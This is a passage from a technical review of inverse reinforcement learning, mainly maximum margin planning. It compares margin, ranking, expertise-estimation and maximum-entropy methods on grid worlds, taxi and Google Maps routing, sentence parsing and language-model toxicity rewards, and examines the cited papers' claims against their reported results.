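In the town example, E takes five minutes with a risk of 1, B takes four with a risk of 2, and D takes six with a risk of 2. MMP learned a weight of 0 on minutes and 1 on risk from E alone. If someone ranks E above B and B above D, the two gaps are b − a and 2a, where a is the weight on minutes and b the weight on risk. Their sum is a + b, which is largest when both weights are about 0.71. Minutes now get a positive weight because B is better than D only on time.

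Yet E and B have equal cost under these weights, so the planner might choose B. Maximising the sum allows one gap to shrink to zero if another grows enough. Maximising the smallest gap would instead give a = 0.32 and b = 0.95, which keeps E clearly ahead.

A ranking also doesn't protect against routes that nobody took. If we know only that B beats D, maximizing the margin puts all the weight on minutes. The planner then chooses C, which takes only three minutes but has a risk of 4. MMP would have considered C because its planner searches every route.

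Castro and colleagues tested the method on a 16 by 16 grid in which even rows were better than odd ones, though this could not be seen from the optimal policy. With four ranks of demonstrators, the policies it learned performed at least 20 per cent better than those learned by Abbeel and Ng's method. They report similar results against MMP but give no figures.

They also applied it to taxi drivers in Hangzhou, using one month of weekday records from a GPS dataset that covers 5,000 taxis. They ranked drivers by how little time they spent without a passenger, and chose ten drivers for each of three ranks. The full program had one weight for each direction of 2,203 road segments and was too large for their computers, so they divided the city into areas and solved each one separately. The learned values were high near bus stations and hospitals and low on mountain roads. They were also low in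 the busy centre, which agrees with an earlier finding that successful drivers often avoid its traffic. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether a driver guided by the learned values would find more passengers.

The method depends on the ranks, though slack allows for a few mistakes in them. Castro and colleagues suggest removing or swapping the demonstrator with the most slack. In an unfinished project on choosing routes, where they had no reliable way to rank drivers, removing such outliers greatly improved the output. But a ranking that is consistently wrong may produce no slack. For example, if some drivers are rarely vacant because they have a contract with a hotel, the method will learn to value the roads around the hotel.

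### Ranked trajectories

Later methods ranked individual trajectories and replaced the hinge with a probability. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, assumes that a trajectory with total reward R is judged better than one with total reward R′ with probability

e^R / (e^R + e^R′).

Training maximises the probability of the observed comparisons. The resulting loss resembles the hinge loss but is smooth and never reaches zero, so even a comparison with a wide margin still affects the reward slightly. The aim is to learn what makes one trajectory better than another and extrapolate beyond the best of them. A year later, D-REX removed the need for human rankings. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of noise to the policy's actions, and assumes that noisier trajectories are worse. This assumption fails if the demonstrator makes a consistent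 mistake that noise sometimes corrects.

Even correct rankings can give the wrong reward. Kim and colleagues construct a case with three actions, in which one demonstrator always takes the best action, two almost always take the second-best, and one takes the worst. The data only compare the worst demonstrator with each of the others. Two of these three comparisons favour the second-best action, so the likelihood is highest when that action gets all the reward. If the data also ranked the best demonstrator above the two middling ones, the same calculation would put all the reward on the best action.

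### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Rankings aren't always available, and in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) try to infer skill from the behaviour itself. Their method, IRLEED, extends maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead of using margins. It describes each demonstrator i by a bias εᵢ, the difference between the weights they act on and the true weights θ, and a precision βᵢ, which measures how reliably they choose the actions that look best to them. They take an action with probability proportional to e raised to βᵢ times the action's value under the weights θ + εᵢ.

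Training adjusts all these quantities together to maximise the probability of the recorded behaviour. The shared weights θ move towards the demonstrators' feature counts, and more precise demonstrators have more influence. If the model's simulated behaviour earns more reward than a demonstrator's behaviour under that demonstrator's presumed weights, training lowers that demonstrator's precision.

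The paper proves that the true θ maximises the likelihood, but adds that it is not the only maximiser. The likelihood depends only on the products βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), so if the biases are unrestricted, an opposite change in every bias cancels any change in θ. Suppose one walker treats a point of risk as worth 1.5 minutes and another treats it as worth 2.5. The true value may be 2, with the walkers erring in opposite directions, or 1.5, with the second walker too cautious. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on a penalty on large biases, or simply on where the optimisation starts.

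IRLEED requires labels identifying who gave each demonstration, but not how good they were. If two people share a label, their different preferences may look like one person's imprecision. If everyone shares a bias, the method cannot separate it from the true reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani report successful tests with simulated and human demonstrations, though successful imitation would not show which θ is right.

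### Rewards without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues use a declared limit on each demonstrator's shortfall instead of modelling human error. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of rewards that respect every limit either shrinks or stays the same. It shrinks if and only if some reward in the set gives the new demonstrator a shortfall above the declared limit.

They prove two guarantees, both for non-negative rewards that sum to 1 and state-action frequencies that also sum to 1, so no shortfall can exceed 1. The first guarantee is useful when the demonstrators, taken together, are nearly optimal. If some mixture of their frequencies differs from the optimal policy's by a total of 0.1, and the same mixture of their limits is 0.05, the optimal policy falls short by at most 0.15 under every remaining reward.

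The second requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit rules it out. No demonstrator has to be close to optimal, but a limit can rule out a seriously wrong reward only if it is nearly tight, meaning close to the demonstrator's actual shortfall under some correct reward. Many mediocre demonstrators can therefore reveal the right behaviour if they are good at different things and the designer knows how mediocre they are.

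In an experiment on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The comparison doesn't cover expertise estimation, because the maximum entropy method treated every demonstrator as equally precise.

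A second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The learned model preferred a perfect answer to a nearly perfect one in 64 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose rules out very little. Among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the one that puts the average demonstrator furthest ahead of a poor baseline policy, so they also need a baseline that really is poor. If the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. They acknowledge that they lack a more principled way to set them.

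The framework can also use rankings: if one demonstrator is known to beat another by at least a certain amount, that becomes another linear constraint. These amounts add up along a chain. If A beats B by at least 0.1 and B beats C by at least 0.2, every reward that satisfies the constraints must separate the best and worst policies by at least 0.3, which excludes the reward that values everything equally.

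### Learning from failures in language models

Margin constraints have also returned in attempts to infer the reward a language model has learned to optimize. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) study models trained with reinforcement learning to write less toxic text. They give the same prompt to the original model and the trained one, treat the trained model's output as better, and look for a reward that explains this preference.

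For each pair, let Δ be the preferred output's reward minus the other's. The basic loss is the hinge max(0, M − Δ), where M is the required margin. The method treats pairs for which Δ is negative or small as "failures" and requires a larger margin for them. Training begins with the clearest errors and then turns to subtler ones, while the extra weight on failures declines. If toxicity labels are available, outputs that the reward misclassifies also count as failures. A separate part of the reward model, with its own penalty on large weights, learns the corrections. The paper also tests a logistic version of the loss, which it calls maximum entropy. With a single choice between two outputs, this has the same form as the T-REX loss.

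This is the opposite of Crusher's filter, which discards the examples that fit worst. Patel and colleagues assume that a badly fitting example exposes a fault in the reward, but it may just be a bad example. The trained model's output won't always be less toxic, and when it isn't, the method requires an especially wide margin in the wrong direction. They acknowledge that the method may treat an ambiguous preference as an error.

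They also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of possible rewards. This result is weaker than it sounds because the set doesn't limit the size of the weights. Any reward that puts the better output first in every failure can meet the larger margin if we multiply it by a big enough number, which doesn't change its preferences. Apart from scale, the new constraints exclude only rewards that score the worse output at least as high as the better one in some failures.

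The main experiment used 20,000 pairs from Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, so higher is better. STARC measures the distance between the learned and true rewards after adjusting for scale, so lower is better.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
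| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found by small Δ | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found by small Δ | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The paper claims that the version without labels recovers the true reward most faithfully, but in its table that version has the worst STARC scores, even though it is the best classifier. The STARC scores of all four failure-aware versions also vary more between runs than those of the standard methods, although the theory was supposed to explain why they would vary less. Only the versions with labels came closer to the true reward, and the method was meant to work without that kind of information.

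The learned reward was still useful for training. When Patel and colleagues used it to retrain a model with 360 million parameters, about 6 per cent of the outputs were toxic, compared with 9 per cent with a standard learned reward and 4 per cent with the true reward. So a reward can improve behaviour on one task even if it differs considerably from the reward that produced the original behaviour.

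The setting has only one step, with the prompt as the state and the whole output as the action. In a long conversation or a task with tools, an early choice changes which later choices are available, and a score for the whole result doesn't show which step was responsible for it. The setting also has no planner to look for the strongest rival, so the margin applies only to the two outputs in each pair. A model that later trains on the reward can find high-scoring outputs that never appeared in any pair, just as the planner in the town found C when the ranking covered only B and D.

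## Measured performance against other methods

The Crusher trials compared learned costs with hand-tuned ones. Further experiments compared MMP with other methods of learning from demonstrations, on tasks ranging from cross-country navigation to sentence parsing.

### Satellite and laser maps

In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues tested MMP on maps divided into squares, with A* as the planner. For the first test, they took features from a satellite image, sorting it into five colour classes and then smoothing it so that each square also carried information about its surroundings. They trained MMP twice on the same region, once with a single path that followed the road and once with a single path that stayed hidden among trees. In a separate region, the first set of weights produced a route along the road and the second produced a route through the trees. They reported these results as pictures,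 without error rates.

The second test used laser readings from a helicopter, with features for elevation, reflectance, colour and local shape. On terrain not used in training, the learned path often matched the teacher's. When it didn't, it still avoided buildings and grass and kept to roads.

Ratliff and colleagues then tried two alternatives on the laser data. The first was a classifier that chose the next square from the same local features plus the distance and direction to the goal. It typically predicted the teacher's next step correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths were poor. Even at 85 per cent, the chance of twenty correct steps in a row is about 4 per cent if the errors are independent. A wrong step can also take the robot to a square unlike any in the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

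For the second alternative, a trainer marked regions of low, medium and high cost, and a regression learned costs from these labels. The trainer knew how the planner worked, could retrain after seeing the results, and had already seen MMP's cost maps. The regression's cost maps looked right, but its loss on held-out paths was clearly higher than MMP's, and the classifier's was much higher than either. Small errors in cost are hard to see on a map but can change the route, as in the park when grass costs about 1.5 times as much as road.

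These tests show that MMP can learn useful costs from very few paths. They don't compare it with feature matching or any other inverse reinforcement learning method, and Ratliff and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the paths. The held-out loss also favours MMP a little, because MMP is the only one of the three methods trained to minimise a bound on that loss.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

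Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared MMP with two probabilistic methods on recordings of 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained the methods on a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, and tested them on the other 7,403. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns.

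The two comparison methods were maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and an action-based model, in which the driver chooses each turn with a probability that depends on the best route available after it. They can assign different probabilities to routes that are equally good. Suppose one route leaves the start by its own road, and two others share a first road and then split. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives the first route a half and the others a quarter each, because it divides the probability at each junction.

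| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

MMP did better than predicting the fastest route, but it improved shared distance by less than half as much as maximum entropy did. Maximum entropy's lead over every other model was significant at the 1 per cent level.

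On this road network, the most likely route under maximum entropy is also the lowest-cost route. Maximum entropy and MMP therefore both predict a single lowest-cost route from a weighted sum of road features, and they differ in how they learn the weights. This means that MMP's lack of route probabilities doesn't explain the difference in performance. The action-based model's weights also did better than MMP's when used in an ordinary planner.

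We would expect this from the valley example. Different drivers, or the same driver at different times of day, may take different routes between the same places, and the features don't include the driver or the time. If no route has a majority, MMP can fail to prefer the most popular one. But Ziebart and colleagues didn't report how often drivers disagreed, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation. They also didn't report MMP's loss function, regularisation weight or step sizes, and poor settings could explain some of the gap.

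### Parsing sentences

A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, usually as a tree. *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2008) treats parsing as planning. Each state is a partly built tree, each action applies a grammar rule to an unfinished branch, and the reward is the score of that rule. The demonstrations were trees for sentences of at most 15 words from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences. The experiments involved learning 3,392 weights and took about 30,000 hours of processor time.

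The experiments compared MMP with the perceptron, maximum entropy and three other methods. The first of these three, the projection method, is a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. The second, MWAL, resembles the perceptron but multiplies the weights by a correction instead of adding one. The third, policy matching, adjusts the rewards until the probabilities of individual actions resemble the expert's choices.

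The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. The first column of results comes from the standard test set. The other two are averages from ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats the experiment, holding out a different tenth of the data each time.

| Method | Standard test, regularised | Cross-validation, λ = 0 | Cross-validation, regularised |
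|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the rules | 84.47 | 86.12 | 86.12 |
| Perceptron | 86.73 | 87.86 | 87.25 |
| MWAL | 87.02 | 87.84 | 86.09 |
| Maximum entropy | 87.69 | 88.28 | 88.16 |
| MMP | 88.11 | 88.45 | 87.91 |
| Policy matching | 88.58 | 88.26 | 88.46 |

Policy matching appears to be the best method on the standard test set. In cross-validation, the differences between policy matching, MMP and maximum entropy were not statistically significant, but all three did significantly better than the perceptron and MWAL. The projection method scored only 76.81 on the standard test set without added regularisation. This comparison is a little unfair to feature matching, because Neu and Szepesvári needed a parser that always returns the same tree and so left out the final step of mixing several policies.

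MMP therefore matched maximum entropy here, although it had done worse on the taxi data. This is possibly because the trees in a treebank follow shared conventions, so similar sentences usually receive similar trees, whereas taxi drivers have no agreed route. Neu and Szepesvári didn't add errors to the trees, so their results don't show how quickly each method would have deteriorated. A hundred passes through the data took about 8 hours with MMP and 13 with maximum entropy, which approximated its sum over all trees with the 50 highest-scoring ones.

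The comparison with the perceptron isolates the effect of the margin. The two unregularised runs differ only in whether training lowers the scores of the rules in the expert's tree, which forces that tree to outscore the others by a margin. Adding the margin raised the cross-validated score by about 0.6 points.

MMP was more sensitive than maximum entropy to the step sizes. On the standard test set without regularisation, MMP scored 88.03 with constant steps, 87.86 with steps proportional to 1/√k in pass k, and 86.30 with steps proportional to 1/k. Maximum entropy stayed between 87.20 and 87.27. Of these three rules, the 2006 paper guarantees convergence to the minimum only for 1/k, and that guarantee requires a positive λ, which these runs didn't have. Overfitting doesn't explain the lower test score with the 1/k rule, because MMP's score on the training sentences was also lower (92.38,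 compared with 93.28 for constant steps). The steps may have shrunk too quickly for the weights to move far enough, although running more than 100 passes brought no further improvement.

Neu and Szepesvári kept the weights that scored best on a separate development set during the 100 passes. This is sensible for building a parser, but the scores don't show how close the final weights came to minimizing the objective.

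### A margin without a planner

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, kept the margin but removed the planner. Their method, RCAL, learns a score q(s, a) for each action in each state and chooses the action with the highest score. It minimises the sum of two terms:

- the average, over the expert's states, of max over a of [q(s, a) + l(a)] − q(s, a*), where a* is the expert's action and l(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for any other;
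- λ times the average, over all recorded transitions, of |q(s, a) − γ max over a′ of q(s′, a′)|.

The first term is an ordinary large-margin classifier. The second treats the scores as long-term values and penalises the size of the rewards they imply. Suppose γ is 0.99, an action has a score of 5, and the best action in the next state has a score of 40. The implied reward is 5 − 0.99 × 40 = −34.6. A classifier with these scores could still choose correctly in both states, but the penalty favours scores that are consistent from one state to the next. RCAL can therefore learn from transitions outside the demonstrations, because they show where actions lead.

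In the main experiment, a simulated car drove on a busy three-lane highway. The expert followed the optimal policy for a reward that favoured speed, penalised leaving the road, and penalised collisions even more. For each length of drive, Piot and colleagues made 100 data sets of five drives and measured the fraction of the expert's total reward that each learner lost. The comparison methods were the same classifier without the second term and two methods that first learn a reward, SCIRL and relative entropy.

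With expert data alone, RCAL did better than the plain classifier, while the two reward-learning methods did badly. Piot and colleagues blame the algorithm that turned the learned rewards into policies, which didn't converge with so little data. When they added 100 short drives with random actions, RCAL beat the plain classifier by a large margin. SCIRL then performed about as well as RCAL, though it used 3,645 features and RCAL needed only 30 small decision trees. RCAL also did best on randomly generated MDPs, most clearly when random transitions were added.

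RCAL uses a margin but doesn't inherit MMP's convergence guarantee, because the maximum inside the absolute value makes its objective non-convex. Piot and colleagues acknowledge that their optimiser may miss the global minimum. Applying the margin to single actions might help when an expert makes occasional mistakes, but their experiments didn't test this because every expert was optimal. They also didn't compare RCAL with MMP.

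### Real drivers on Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compares MMP with several probabilistic methods on far more data. The demonstrations were trips by people using the app's navigation. Before training, the researchers removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS quality or were unusually long. They tested the methods on 360,000 trips in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando.

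The researchers also built a method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), that includes MMP as a special case. It combines a planner that returns the best route with a model of drivers who choose at random:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm calculates the best total reward from every road segment to the destination.
2. For a chosen number of steps H, the method repeatedly replaces each segment's value with log Σ e^(reward of the next move + value after it), where the sum runs over the possible moves.
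3. From each point on the demonstrated route, a simulated driver follows the resulting random policy for H steps and then takes the best route to the destination.
4. The update compares the segments these simulated trips visit with those the demonstration visits.

Setting H to infinity gives maximum entropy, because the driver chooses at random for the whole trip. Setting H to 1 gives Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the action-based model from the taxi study. With H = 0 there is no random stage. The simulated trips from later points on the demonstration cancel out of the update, leaving the demonstrated visits minus those of the best route from the start. If the loss is part of the reward, this is MMP's update.

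Suppose two roads to the destination have costs of 10 and 11. A stochastic policy takes the second road about 27 per cent of the time. If real drivers do the same, the average update is zero because the costs already explain their behaviour. Under MMP, every trip on the second road has positive slack because the first road has a lower cost.

The table shows the percentage of driving routes that each method predicted exactly, for four kinds of reward. The first is linear and weights general features such as travel time and road type. The second has a separate parameter for every road segment, the third is a small neural network, and the fourth is the sum of the second and third.

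| Method | Linear | One parameter per segment | Neural network | Network and segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMP (LEARCH version) | 42.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian | 45.2 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 50.3 |

MMP came last with every kind of reward, for both driving and two-wheelers such as mopeds. Its smallest gap to maximum entropy in the table is 0.7 points, nearly six standard errors by the researchers' test, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. RHIP's lead over the next-best method is only 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers.

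Training started from hand-tuned costs that predicted 42.7 per cent of the driving routes. MMP with a linear reward ended slightly below that figure, and the average overlap between predicted and actual routes fell from 68 to 65 per cent. For two-wheelers, exact matches rose from 44.8 to 46.9 per cent, but the overlap again fell slightly.

The settings may have contributed. For MMP alone, the researchers list a fixed bias slightly larger than the margin, presumably to keep costs positive after subtracting the loss. If this bias remained in the costs during testing, which the researchers don't specify, it would have penalised routes for having many segments, whatever their length. The average drive had about 100 segments, so the effect could be considerable.

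Changing MMP's reward model improved accuracy more than replacing MMP with another method. Giving each road segment its own parameter raised MMP's accuracy by 6.1 points, while keeping the linear reward and switching to maximum entropy raised accuracy by 2.8 points. A map error in Nottingham suggests why. The map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so drivers who used the road seemed to be choosing a bad route. A linear reward could explain their choice only by lowering the penalty for private roads everywhere. A separate parameter for that segment corrected the error, so the drivers' choice no longer looked sub-optimal.

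Adding the neural network to the segment parameters lowered MMP's accuracy by 1.7 points but raised the accuracy of the other methods. The paper doesn't explain this. The objective is no longer convex in the network's parameters, so the optimiser may have found a poor solution, or the margin may interact badly with a more flexible reward. The paper doesn't include a plot of MMP's slack during training, which could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

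All these scores measure agreement with the routes drivers took, which aren't always the routes they would prefer. Someone who follows the app's directions is partly demonstrating how the app already ranks routes. The researchers acknowledge that, even after filtering, their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences. They also didn't compare filtered with unfiltered trips, so the results don't show how much bad demonstrations worsen each method's performance.

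### Claims about noise and convergence

The taxi paper is an early source for the claim that MMP handles imperfect demonstrators badly. Ziebart and colleagues write that MMP has "significant drawbacks" when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than every alternative, but they don't say what the drawbacks are. In their experiment, MMP predicted the routes of imperfect drivers less accurately than maximum entropy did. They measured behaviour and didn't report MMP's objective or how its weights changed during training.

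*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* makes the broader claim that MMP "lacks robustness to real-world noise" and has lost favour to "more stable and accurate" probabilistic policies, citing the survey by Osa and colleagues for the second point. The paper's own results support "accurate", again as a measurement of behaviour, but they suggest that MMP is more stable. The maximum-entropy loss had large spikes when rewards came close to zero, and the researchers prove that it can become infinite for the same reason as in the earlier loop example. MMP can't fail in this way. The researchers controlled the problem by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

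Some claims in MMP's favour are also too strong. The 2006 paper says the margin builds in "a degree of robustness". In the parsing comparison, the margin improved the held-out scores, which supports robustness to new sentences but doesn't show robustness to bad demonstrations.

Neu and Szepesvári state that MMP's loss prevents all-zero weights from minimising the objective. The two walkers who alternate between the market and the church are a counterexample. Both routes have the same loss under their version too, so zero weights still minimise the objective. Parsing scores could not have revealed this property of the objective.

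Experiments that tracked the objective, such as the solver benchmarks, didn't vary the quality of the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues varied the noise in their grid experiments but measured only behaviour. None of these studies measured how the distance between MMP's weights and the minimum of its objective changes as demonstrations get worse. They therefore provide no direct evidence that sub-optimal demonstrations stop the optimiser from converging, and they don't directly test how quickly it converges with such demonstrations.
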